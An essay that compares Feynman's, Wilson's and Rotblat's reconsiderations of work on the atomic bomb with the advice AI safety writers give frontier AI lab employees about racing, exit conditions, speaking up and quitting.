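# Feynman's "you stop thinking" remark about Los Alamos and its use as advice to AI lab employees

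## What Feynman said in 1975 and 1981

Richard Feynman (1918–1988) was an American physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb in his twenties and shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics for later work on quantum electrodynamics. In a 1975 lecture about the bomb project, he remarked that he and his colleagues had started for a good reason, had come to enjoy the work, and had stopped thinking. In a 1981 BBC television interview he went further, saying that Germany's defeat had removed his reason for building the bomb and that it never occurred to him to reconsider. Writers on AI safety now use these remarks to advise employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to check whether their reason for taking the job still holds. The strength of that advice depends partly on what Feynman said, and people often quote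 the lecture and the interview as if they were one statement.

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help. Its design laboratory opened in 1943 at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Many of the scientists joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. Germany's surrender on 8 May 1945 removed that reason, but the work at Los Alamos continued. The first test explosion, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert almost ten weeks later, on 16 July. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

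### The 1975 talk

Feynman gave the talk *Los Alamos From Below* at the University of California, Santa Barbara, as one of nine lectures of Los Alamos reminiscences, and Caltech later printed it. The title refers to his rank on the project. He joined as a doctoral student and rose to lead a group of four under the physicist Hans Bethe. Senior people had big decisions to worry about, but Feynman says he "worried about no big decisions". Most of the talk is comic, and much of it is about mail censors and safecracking. The remark people now quote is a few sentences near the end.

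The story starts when Robert Wilson, whose whole Princeton group went on to Los Alamos, visited Feynman in his room at Princeton. Wilson later became head of the Research Division at Los Alamos, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*. He had money for secret work on a method of separating uranium isotopes, with the final aim of making a bomb. He told Feynman about it because he was sure that anyone who knew would see the need to join. Feynman said no. Wilson told him the meeting was at three o'clock and that he would see him there. Feynman said no again and went back to his thesis, but after about three minutes he began to pace the floor. Feynman thought that a bomb was obviously possible, and the idea that Hitler's Germany might build it first was "very much of a fright". He went to the meeting, and by four o'clock he had a desk and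 was calculating how much current an ion beam could carry.

That afternoon is the only place in the talk where Feynman describes weighing whether to work on the bomb at all. He does not explain there why he first refused, but he did in a BBC interview six years later. In the edited transcript, *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* (Feynman, 1998), he says that he did not want to interrupt his research for "this odd job", and he mentions the moral problem of war work only in passing. He changed his mind because he knew of no reason why the Americans could build the bomb and the Germans could not. This is the race argument that building a dangerous technology is justified because someone worse would otherwise build it first.

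The talk then covers three years of anecdotes leading up to the Trinity test. Feynman watched the explosion from twenty miles away, through a truck windshield. People at Los Alamos celebrated, and he sat on the end of a jeep and beat drums. Wilson was moping, and when Feynman asked why, Wilson said they had made a terrible thing. Feynman replied that Wilson had started it and had got them into it.

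Feynman then explained that he and the others had started for a good reason, worked very hard to accomplish something, and found it a pleasure and an excitement. "And you stop thinking, you know; you just stop." He said Wilson was the only one still thinking about it at that moment.

In the printed talk, Feynman brings up the German danger to explain why he joined, but he never mentions Germany's defeat, which came two months before Trinity. He also doesn't say that anything he did was wrong. Wilson seems to have been "still thinking about" the bomb itself, the terrible thing, more than the reason for building it.

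The recording of *Los Alamos from below* differs slightly from the printed text. In a transcript made by software, Feynman says that "after you thought at the beginning, you stopped thinking". The first half of that, which the printed text lacks, makes the claim more precise, because it says that people did think once, at the start, and then never did so again. The transcript also has "you don't stop to think" where the print has "you stop thinking", but the same software turned Los Alamos into "Las Almas", so the difference is weak evidence of what he said. The recording doesn't mention Germany's defeat either.

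### The 1981 interview

In the BBC interview, for the science series *Horizon*, Feynman raises the moral question himself and is much more exact about it. He says he began the work, first at Princeton and then at Los Alamos, because of the German danger. Everybody worked very hard together, and on any project like that, he says, you keep trying to succeed once you have decided to do it. But "what I did—immorally I would say—was to not remember the reason", he admits. Germany's defeat changed that reason, and "not the singlest thought came to my mind" that he had to reconsider why he was continuing.

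The 1975 remark describes a mood that the whole group shared and gives no date when anyone should have snapped out of it. In 1981, Feynman was talking about himself: he forgot his reason for doing the work, and he should have remembered it when Germany surrendered. Only the 1981 remark supports the advice that people should check whether their original reason still holds. The 1975 remark has the better phrase, which is probably why the two get merged into a speech Feynman never gave, in which he and his friends stop thinking and carry on past Germany's surrender. Both texts also appear in *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* (Feynman and Robbins, 1999), and a reader who remembers the book could easily run them together.

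The merged version is close to what Feynman believed, if his friend Danny Hillis remembers correctly. Hillis co-founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, where Feynman worked in the 1980s. In *The Manhattan Project and its influence on scientists*, a Web of Stories recollection filmed in 2016, Hillis says he thinks Feynman told him that the scientists were too caught up in the technical wonder of the bomb to notice, on the day of victory in Europe, that their original reason for building it was gone. By Hillis's account, they were just about to get it working, and it never really occurred to them to stop. This version applies the 1981 point about Germany to the group, as Feynman's 1975 remark did.

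This support is second-hand and not quite independent. Hillis was speaking more than thirty years after the interview, and one of his two listeners was Christopher Sykes, who had produced the *Horizon* film. Hillis also recalls that Feynman wanted Thinking Machines to run like Los Alamos, with group leaders and seminars. Feynman still regarded Los Alamos as the model for organising technical work, whatever he had come to think about May 1945.

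Feynman was recalling events from thirty or more years earlier, and his details vary. In 1975 he says he drummed on the jeep after Trinity, but in 1981 he says it was after Hiroshima. He may have done it both times. In 1981 he also dwells on the contrast between the drunken parties in New Mexico and the people dying in Japan at the same time. It is safer to read both statements as an older man's judgement on his younger self than as a record of what he thought in the spring of 1945.

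### How the thinking stopped

Taken together, the two accounts suggest that Feynman started with a good reason, which was to stop Hitler from having the only bomb. That reason committed him to building a working bomb, which he could pursue every day without mentioning Hitler. The work was hard and he loved it. After that, nothing in the job gave him an occasion to recall the reason, since the calculations were the same after Germany surrendered in May 1945 as before. He never says this last part outright, but it fits what he does say.

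An episode in the middle of the 1975 talk shows how much hearing the purpose of their work just once can motivate people. Predicting how much energy a bomb would release took more arithmetic than people at Los Alamos could do with hand calculators. Stanley Frankel, a physicist, worked out how to do it with IBM business machines, passing decks of punched cards from one machine to the next. The operators were young men from the Army's Special Engineer Detachment. The Army had told them nothing, so they punched in numbers they didn't understand, and they finished three problems in nine months.

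Feynman took over the group and said that the first thing was to let its members know what they were doing. Oppenheimer got permission from security, and Feynman gave the group a lecture. They responded, "We're fighting a war! We see what it is!" They started working nights without supervision, invented better programs, and finished nine problems in three months, nine times the old rate. The lecture doesn't explain the whole increase, because the group had also begun running two or three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colours. But by Feynman's account, the people who found the improvements were those who now knew what the numbers were for.

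Shortly before the Trinity test, the physicist Robert Christy asked for the predicted energy of the actual design within a month or less. Feynman told him it was impossible, then thought again and asked the operators on the blackboard whether they could do it. They offered to work double shifts and overtime. During the work, Feynman's wife Arline, who had tuberculosis, died in Albuquerque. When he came back, he found the operators running cards of three colours instead of one, and they told him to get out. They had noticed that a mistake on one card spreads only to its neighbours at each cycle. They were therefore correcting errors by running a small deck of the ten cards around the mistake, which went faster than the full deck of fifty, and then putting the corrected cards back into the full deck. They finished the calculation in time.

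Arline Feynman died on 16 June 1945, which places the most frantic stretch of work in the talk more than five weeks after Germany surrendered. Feynman tells the story as a tribute to some very clever boys and doesn't mention the date. The purpose the operators had shouted out was the war, and the war with Japan was still going on, but Feynman's own reason no longer applied. His lecture had given the group enormous energy, but neither he nor they had any plan to check later whether what he had told them was still true.

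Frankel had lost control of the machine room because he caught what Feynman calls the computer disease. He sat making one tabulator print a table of arctangents, which Los Alamos already had, because he delighted in seeing it done. Other people notice that kind of absorption because work on the real problem stalls, and in this case they replaced him. Feynman was just as absorbed, but his absorption moved the project forward, so nobody had reason to interrupt it.

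### What complicates the lesson

A few minutes before the Wilson story, Feynman tells the same audience about Sunday walks in the canyons with the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann gave him the idea that "you don't have to be responsible for the world that you're in". Feynman says that he developed a powerful sense of social irresponsibility as a result, and that it had made him a very happy man ever since. He is partly joking, and he doesn't connect this to his later description of how he stopped thinking. Still, the remark makes him an awkward choice of moral authority. He may also have exaggerated the advice in retelling it. When Weiner asked him about von Neumann nine years earlier, in *Interview of Richard Feynman* (1966), Feynman recalled only that von Neumann gave useful advice and sometimes came along on the walks.

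Feynman did start thinking about the bomb again after the war, and by his own account he got it wrong. Sitting in a New York restaurant, he worked out how much of the city a Hiroshima-sized bomb would destroy. When he saw people building a bridge or a road, he thought they were crazy, because it would all be gone soon. In 1975 he cheerfully pointed out that he had been wrong about the bridges for thirty years, and said he was glad other people had had the sense to go ahead. In the 1981 interview he calls his state of mind "a kind of depressive condition" and allows that it may have come from his wife's death as much as from the bomb. People who use him to argue for reconsidering tend to leave out that when he did so, late and in grief, he made a confident and mistaken forecast. This bears on when and in what state of mind people should reconsider.

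He also never says, in the talk or in the interview, that he should have left Los Alamos. He still calls his reason for starting a good one. He uses the word "immorally" for forgetting that reason, and so not asking whether to continue. He doesn't say what he would have decided. Wilson later wished he had left, and another physicist, Joseph Rotblat, did leave, but neither case shows what Feynman would have done if he had reconsidered.

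There was an argument for staying at Los Alamos, and Feynman's close friend Paul Olum, a mathematician who had been his assistant there, accepted it. In an interview with the University of Oregon's student newspaper, Emerald (1982), Olum said he had believed that the bomb was probably appropriate because the country was at war and invading Japan might kill hundreds of thousands of people. He does not say when he came to believe this. But the argument did not depend on Germany, so a physicist who reconsidered on 8 May 1945 could still have used it as a reason to stay.

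## Two physicists who did reconsider: Robert Wilson and Joseph Rotblat

Feynman remembered Wilson as the only person at Los Alamos still thinking about the bomb on the day of the Trinity test. Feynman gave some of the others too little credit. Months earlier, Wilson had called a meeting to ask why the laboratory was still building a bomb when Germany was about to lose the war. A roomful of people argued about it and decided to carry on. By then Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had worked in Wilson's group, had gone home because he had learned that Germany was not building a bomb.

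### Wilson's meeting

Wilson had been a pacifist before the war. In the 1982 interview held by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he says he asked himself the moral question before he joined. He also asked Oppenheimer why the Russians had no part in the project, since he expected terrible problems after the war if they were left out. Oppenheimer changed the subject. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, by contrast, spent most of his time at Los Alamos discussing what the bomb would do to the world after the war, and Wilson calls him "almost the conscience of the project".

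Wilson put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" ("gadget" was the laboratory's word for the bomb). The title was a joke about the solemn lectures he had sat through at Princeton. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with military intelligence. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer, who came. Wilson places the meeting between January and April 1945, in a very cold cyclotron building, with perhaps twenty people there. In the Oppenheimer documentary *Day After Trinity* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), he says there were thirty to fifty.

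By Wilson's account, Oppenheimer dominated the discussion and made the main argument. Delegates were due to meet in San Francisco on 25 April to set up the United Nations, and Oppenheimer argued that they needed to know an atomic bomb was possible before they organised the peace. The scientists also suspected that the military would try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone had demonstrated it dramatically. Secrecy would not protect anyone for long, because others could build a bomb too. The scientists therefore agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it, and everyone went back to work.

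This is a respectable argument, and it doesn't depend on Germany. But the laboratory didn't test the bomb in time. The delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, almost three weeks before Trinity, so they wrote it without the knowledge of the bomb that the meeting had wanted them to have. Wilson mentions no second meeting to ask whether the argument still held. In 1982 he calls the conclusion a "rationalization". The argument also supported only showing the world the bomb, not dropping it on a city. Wilson later said he felt betrayed when the United States bombed Japan without a peaceful demonstration, according to Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer, *American Prometheus*, which the blog Word and Silence excerpts.

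The physicist Victor Weisskopf also sat through the meeting's intense discussion of whether to go on building the bomb, but Bird and Sherwin quote him as saying that "the thought of quitting did not even cross my mind". The discussion was about what the laboratory should do. Each person there could also have asked what he himself should do, and might have reached a different answer. Wilson says he knew of nobody who suggested leaving, and that it "simply was not in the air".

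Wilson did not stop to think on the day Germany surrendered either. In the second part of the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's film *The Day after Trinity*, his wife Jane recalls a very nice party at which he was euphoric and started throwing garbage cans around. Wilson says he would like to think that he would have taken stock then and left Los Alamos. He says "We as automatons were doing it", and he cannot understand why he didn't leave, given everything he believed before, during and after the war.

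Unlike Feynman, who regretted never asking whether to continue, Wilson did ask, in public and against his director's advice, but he later regretted staying. His case counts against the view that reconsidering is enough. He reconsidered early and among colleagues, with his director there to make the best argument for finishing the job, and he reached an answer that he later rejected. When he heard about Hiroshima, he felt so ill that he thought he would vomit. After the war he gave up his security clearance and never worked on bombs again. He also helped to organise the Association of Los Alamos Scientists, according to Hiroshima & Nagasaki Remembered's *Robert Wilson (1914-2000)*.

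### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat (1908–2005) came from Warsaw to Liverpool in 1939 to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. He had already seen that a bomb might be possible, and he spent months in what he calls mental torture over whether to work on one. His old professor in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, told him that the decision was a matter for Rotblat's own conscience, but that he would not do it himself. After Germany overran Poland, Rotblat justified the work as deterrence, reasoning that Hitler would be less likely to use a bomb if the other side had one too. He describes this in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, which Sherwin recorded in 1989.

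He reached Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team, led by Chadwick. In March, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 memoir, Rotblat recalls Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was stunned, because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. Bohr came to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to listen to the BBC news, and also talked to him about a coming arms race between East and West.

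Neither of these made Rotblat leave. Shortly before his death, he told The New York Review of Books that the news about the German programme was decisive. He had already been growing doubtful for months, because building the bomb was taking the Americans an enormous amount of money and manpower, and he did not believe that Germany could do it faster or more cheaply while fighting a war. He says Chadwick told him in October 1944 that, according to intelligence, the Germans were not working on a bomb. The news was about two years old. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg’s last reactor experiment* notes that Germany had given nuclear research a lower priority after its military setbacks of 1942.

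Rotblat asked to leave. Chadwick was unhappy and warned that the Americans would take it badly. The decision lay with Captain Peer de Silva, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, who produced a thick dossier on Rotblat as a Soviet spy. According to the dossier, he planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. The dossier was partly based on fact, since he had been meeting a young woman in Santa Fe. He says he was helping her through a bad time, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule. The agents had written down dates and places, so he could show that some of the meetings they recorded had never happened.

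De Silva admitted that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife Tola, whom he had left behind in Poland. He was in fact worried about her, and she did not survive the war. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Decades later, Wilson said that he knew of nobody who had left. He may not have known why Rotblat, a member of his own cyclotron group, had gone.

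Holdren's obituary of Rotblat in *Science*, *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, and AI safety writers now hold him up as an example for lab staff. Historians have been more cautious. Brown, Rotblat's biographer, writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025) that the departure was "far more complicated than the moralistic account" in the memoir, though no less noble. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers in his archive are inconsistent with parts of his story. For example, he said a box with all his Los Alamos documents vanished on a train to New York, but his archive in Cambridge holds many papers from Los Alamos.

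The historian Barton Bernstein has also doubted Rotblat's memory of the Groves dinner, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took charge, so the remark is in character. The date of Chadwick's news is less certain. Sherwin questioned it in the interview because Alsos, the American intelligence mission, found direct evidence on the German programme only later, at Strasbourg. Rotblat insisted on October and said that intelligence had known something earlier. But The New York Review of Books, relying on e-mails from him, connects his decision to the Strasbourg evidence. It is safest to say that he left in late 1944, that the German news was probably his main reason, and that his missing wife and a hostile security office may have made it easier to go.

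Rotblat told Sherwin that the other scientists at Los Alamos did not have the intelligence he got from Chadwick, and Wilson says that they understood only at the end of the war how little the Germans had achieved. Pablo, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that Rotblat acted on information available to every scientist there. This is half right, because anyone there could see that the war in Europe might end before the bomb was ready. It would be unfair to blame the others for not leaving with Rotblat in December 1944, but they no longer had this excuse from May 1945, when everyone knew that Germany had surrendered.

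Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb, and because he had to keep quiet about his reasons, it could not persuade anyone else to reconsider. His influence came later. After Hiroshima he decided to campaign against nuclear weapons and to move into medical physics, where he could see that his work did some good. He signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, a warning about the hydrogen bomb, and helped build the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to press for arms control. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Even so, he wrote in his memoir that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if the same situation arose again.

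### Reasons that did not depend on Germany

Rotblat also discusses in his memoir why others stayed. He had to rely on conversations from before he announced his decision and on much later ones, so some of the answers may reflect hindsight. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and they meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat says that these scientists, who had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most had no moral scruples about the project and were content to let someone else decide.

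Only the answer about Japan is a justification for building the bomb. The other two explain why people wanted to finish (curiosity) and why they kept quiet (fear for their careers).

The case for ending the war sooner, which Feynman's friend Olum accepted, was serious. Robert Krohn, a young physicist at Los Alamos, says in the film that the American troops waiting to land in Japan "were happy for the bomb, believe me." In June 1945 a scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised the government on how to use the bomb. Its report, which Word and Silence quotes from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, mentions the chance to save American lives. It also suggests that military use might help prevent future wars, much as Oppenheimer had argued at Wilson's meeting.

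It is unclear how many people stayed for these reasons. Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's younger brother and also a physicist on the project, says that nobody slowed down when Germany surrendered, and that this was not because they understood what the bomb meant for Japan. "The machinery had caught us in its trap", he says. Nielsen (2023), in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, similarly regards saving lives as a later justification that played little or no part in most participants' early thinking. Both may well be right about motives, but there can be a good reason for staying even if hardly anyone stayed because of it. The panel's report shows that the argument about saving lives had been written down before the bomb was dropped.

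The new reasons for building the bomb also implied a different use for it. Rotblat had wanted a deterrent, which ideally would never be used. Ending the war with Japan meant using the bomb, or at least threatening to, against a country that had none. Wilson said he had thought he was fighting the Nazis, "not the Japanese particularly". A physicist who accepted the argument about Japan in May 1945 was making a new decision, even if he simply kept working.

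That decision could have gone either way, depending on whether an invasion would otherwise be necessary, whether a warning or demonstration might be enough, and whether one person's departure would change anything. Informed people disagreed even about the basic facts. General Dwight Eisenhower later recalled telling the Secretary of War in July 1945 that Japan was ready to surrender and the bomb was unnecessary. Frank Oppenheimer never came to think he should have refused the work, but he thought it would have been good to stop a little sooner, "maybe after VE day".

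Scientists could also object without leaving the project. Leo Szilárd, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, had joined Albert Einstein in urging President Roosevelt in 1939 to start an atomic project. In the summer of 1945 he circulated a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had seen the terms of surrender and refused them. The petition addressed the question that was still open, what to do with the bomb. Other scientists in Chicago proposed that the government demonstrate the bomb instead of dropping it on a target. Wilson travelled there about once a month as a courier and brought talk of a demonstration back to Los Alamos, though he did not remember knowing about the formal proposal. The scientific panel rejected the idea, saying that it could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

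## How AI safety writers put the lesson to lab employees

AI safety writers seldom quote either of Feynman's remarks when they address lab employees. They usually teach the same lesson through Rotblat, who left, Szilárd, who petitioned, or Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war analyst who learned in 1961 that he had spent years countering a threat that did not exist. Some writers ask lab staff to reconsider why they are there, some to speak up, and some to quit. These are different requests, though people often conflate them. A person can reconsider and stay, speak up and stay, or quit in silence as Rotblat did.

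Writers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, rarely quote Feynman on the bomb. One LessWrong reader quotes his recollection of thinking it useless to build bridges, as an example of worrying too much. The reader is arguing that people should still have children despite the danger from AI. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, the user cxr displays the 1981 confession on a profile page without mentioning AI. One likely reason for the neglect is that Feynman confessed to not thinking, which gives a lab employee nothing to copy, whereas Rotblat and Szilárd each took action.

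### Checking that the race is real

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) argues that brilliant and well-meaning people twice sped up the development of dangerous weapons because they wrongly believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy. Szilárd helped start the Manhattan Project, but Germany decided against a comparable effort in 1942. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. Ellsberg had been working on this supposed "missile gap" at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force.

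Ellsberg's RAND sounds a lot like Feynman's Los Alamos. He worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer, and at lunch his colleagues talked only about work. He didn't join the generous pension plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield has heard people worried about AI say the same about their pensions. Ellsberg later wrote that he had been working "conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem". Unlike Feynman, he had never forgotten his reason for the work, and it kept him reading secret studies late into the night. But the reason was false, and thinking about it more would not have helped him without better information.

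Belfield feared that AI experts would make the same mistake about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most things a human can). They might believe that an untrustworthy rival was about to build it, and support a national crash programme to build it first. A US programme that took the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would have cost about $84 billion a year. Belfield thought the most likely motive was fear of China. He advised experts to confirm that the rival was really rushing to build AGI, for example by checking whether its best researchers had stopped publishing and where its computing power was. He also advised them to be wary of demands for secrecy and not to give up their power too easily.

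A commenter asked what keeping that power would mean, since the bomb scientists had used theirs very effectively. Belfield replied that scientists shouldn't join the calls for a race just because it seems inevitable, and that they don't have to stay if the race turns out to be imaginary and they have no influence. In 1949 Oppenheimer, Fermi and Bethe strongly opposed building the hydrogen bomb, but the government overruled them and they went on working on it. Ellsberg thought the only person to leave that programme was his own father, a factory designer, who kept it secret. Belfield sees leaving, or threatening to leave, as a way to influence a project, but he mainly asks people to think before they join a race or call for one.

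Other commenters objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight and had picked two cases that suited him. The Americans had also made the opposite mistake, expecting the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield conceded that he had not shown a general pattern. He wanted a machine learning researcher to remember the story at the right moment and ask, "wait am I in an Ellsberg situation?" Using two cases this way is reasonable, as long as the researcher then checks whether the situation really is similar.

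Pablo's comment on the post is closer to Feynman's confession. He pointed out that people who have invested heavily in a project become much less likely to abandon it, even after they learn that there is no race. Belfield agreed that stopping is probably harder than never starting, and added that the United States did not slow its missile programme in the early 1960s either. He said institutions were part of the reason. For example, the Soviet biological weapons programme had a large military and industrial lobby with a stake in its growth. Feynman blamed only himself, but even an employee who remembers the original reason may work among people and departments that depend on the project continuing.

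### Four kinds of moral choice

Nielsen put the comparison to AI workers directly in 2023, in remarks before a private screening of *Oppenheimer*. He had worked on AI and, in the 1990s, at Los Alamos, though not on weapons. He began by describing a senior person at an AI startup who had told him that humanity had about a 50% chance of extinction from AI. When Nielsen asked why they worked there, they replied, "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car".

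Some LessWrong readers doubted that the person meant it, since someone that senior could surely afford a house and car on another salary. Nielsen says he often meets people who worry about AI and build it anyway, and that their justifications are sometimes well thought out but too often seem self-serving. The person at the startup remembered the danger and had an answer ready, which is a different failing from Feynman's forgetting why he was building the bomb.

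Nielsen then sketches four kinds of moral choice. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall gave the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union, apparently out of conscience, and Nielsen thinks they made a terrible mistake. Oppenheimer feared the Nazis but also wanted success, and his later explanations sound to Nielsen like self-justification. Wilson joined on principle, stayed after Germany surrendered and regretted it. Nielsen says he half-heartedly considered leaving then, which is more favorable to Wilson than his own account. Nielsen also quotes Wilson's words to Feynman after Trinity, but Feynman appears only as the exuberant man who hears them.

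Rotblat is Nielsen's fourth case and the one he admires most. Nielsen admits he is tempted by the argument that one person can't change the outcome and may therefore take part. Rotblat didn't expect his departure to affect the bomb either, but Nielsen argues that it started a line of thought that led to the Pugwash Conferences and so to nuclear arms control. One person's life is weak evidence for this, and Rotblat might have campaigned after the war even if he had stayed until the end, as Wilson and Szilárd did.

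Nielsen asked his audience to understand the choices made at Los Alamos and reflect on what those choices mean for their own work. He did not tell them to quit, and said he wasn't yet confident about which choices to recommend.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

The most practical advice is in William Saunders's *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), which doesn't mention Feynman. Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on the Alignment and Superalignment teams, which were preparing for AI systems smarter than the people supervising them. While there, he sometimes dreamed about being a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. He thinks he might have joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler. He would like to think that he would then have resigned like Rotblat or signed Szilárd's petition, but he admits he doesn't know.

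Saunders doesn't trust himself to work out the best action case by case, because he could be misinformed or swayed by the people around him. After all, there were plausible arguments both for joining the Manhattan Project and for bombing Japan. So he looks for principles that would still serve people well if they had misjudged their situation.

Saunders defines a race using two competitors, Alice and Bob. Alice is racing if she does something that would otherwise be bad for the world and justifies it by saying that it improves her chance of beating Bob and that the world is better off if she wins. This holds even if she thinks her speed has no effect on Bob's. Saunders tells readers that if they work at a Western lab and think AGI should ideally arrive more slowly, their employer is in a race.

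Feynman went to the three o'clock meeting at Princeton because of this race argument. It stops being true if Bob falls far behind or turns out to be no worse than Alice.

Saunders therefore tells anyone in a race to write down the conditions under which they would stop, and to have a plan for stopping. He suggests stopping when the lead is so large that there is no need to go faster, or when either competitor changes in a way that makes it less important who wins. A lab that stopped could move people from making models more capable to making products and improving the reliability of its existing models. Saunders considers sending everyone home unrealistic and unhelpful.

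Feynman had no such exit condition. A note to reconsider if Germany was out of the race would have given him a reason to stop and think on 8 May 1945. Saunders holds himself to a stricter standard and would have wanted to stop as soon as Hitler was in fact unlikely to get the bomb. Most people at Los Alamos didn't know this until years later, and an exit condition is not much use to someone who can't find out whether it has been met.

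For this reason Saunders also demands accurate knowledge of rivals, and warns people not to "race your own shadow". He thinks public test results show that the race among Western labs is fairly close. But a competitor that has kept up by copying the leader may not be able to overtake it. On China, he wants people to track actual data centre construction rather than make rough guesses about how fast China could build. He also wants racers to try negotiation even if they expect it to fail, since it requires little compared with racing.

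The advice is weakest on how to word the conditions. Saunders doesn't say how large a lead is large enough, and someone who loves the work could always decide that the lead is still too small. A useful exit condition needs to be almost as hard to dispute as Germany's surrender, which was a public event with a date.

Saunders also lists warning signs that people can no longer uphold their own principles. Their leaders withhold information or power from them. Nobody corrects bad decisions or seriously considers alternatives. They don't trust the people in charge to behave responsibly, and they see no way to hold them accountable. He thinks the safest default then is to leave.

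Saunders saw such signs at OpenAI. He started thinking about his principles when the company was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. Its highest risk level, "Critical", covered systems that could endanger humanity, but the first draft did not rule out releasing such a system. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether OpenAI might sometimes want to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment, and OpenAI promised not to release systems at the "High" or "Critical" level unless it could lower the risk. Saunders credits the company for this, and the episode shows that employees who speak up can sometimes change a policy.

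Saunders was still uneasy, because the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a system was safe enough, and outsiders had no clear role. He saw almost no serious effort to plan an exit, check on rivals or find an alternative to racing. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Saunders lost trust in the old board's ability to govern and in the leadership's good faith. He had proposed ideas to the people in power but felt ignored, and he eventually resigned.

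Saunders had planned to leave quietly, to avoid causing trouble for colleagues who still thought it worth staying. He changed his mind because of OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing employees could lose vested equity, potentially worth millions of dollars, if they criticised the company. OpenAI kept the agreements secret from current staff and began to undo them only after they became public. Rotblat also had to keep his reasons for leaving from the colleagues who might have learned most from them.

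Saunders left his lab but does not ask everyone else to do the same. He asks people who are thinking of joining a lab to consider the alternatives first, and he suggests that industry staff consider moving to civil society. He asks those who stay to think again and decide in advance how they would face a decision that risks disaster. If they don't, he warns, each of them will be "a passive participant, shepherded along" until it is too late to act.

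### Posts that ask staff to quit

*Do you work at an AI lab?*, a LessWrong post whose title continues "Please quit", makes a much blunter request. It tells staff at Anthropic, Google and other companies that they are smart enough to see through the wishful thinking, and supplies a resignation e-mail for them to send. One reader, who put the chance of AI killing everyone at over 50%, replied that a quitter's replacement would probably do capabilities work almost as well and care far less about the risk. The author then proposed two ways for staff to speak up without quitting. They could strike until their employers drop capabilities research in favour of alignment research, and they could form a union.

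Another reader objected to the implication that lab staff already agree with the author and are lying to themselves. The reader wrote that such claims are often false, and that they annoy people just as a believer annoys an atheist by telling him that he secretly knows God exists. Using Feynman's remark as advice raises the same problem. Feynman was describing himself when he said he had stopped thinking, but telling a lab researcher that she has stopped thinking is an accusation, and the person making it usually can't know whether it is true.

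Samin makes a narrower demand in *Anthropic employees*, a post from about 2025, urging Anthropic staff to think for themselves and stop deferring to their chief executive, Dario Amodei, on politics. Samin says dozens of them do capabilities work at Anthropic that they would refuse to do at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because they believe the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. Samin thinks they are wrong, and that Anthropic's participation makes disaster more likely and brings it closer. But Samin asks them to stop capabilities work, not necessarily to leave Anthropic, and tolerates alignment work there, so some employees could meet the demand by changing teams.

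### The appeals of 2026

In early 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his departure in a public letter, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". This resembles Feynman's admission that he forgot his reason for working on the bomb, though Sharma did not specify why he was leaving.

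Far more employees spoke up while keeping their jobs. In July, staff at several frontier labs signed a letter urging the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports more than 1,100 signers, and *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports more than 1,300. By comparison, Belfield notes that seventy scientists signed Szilárd's petition, which never reached President Truman.

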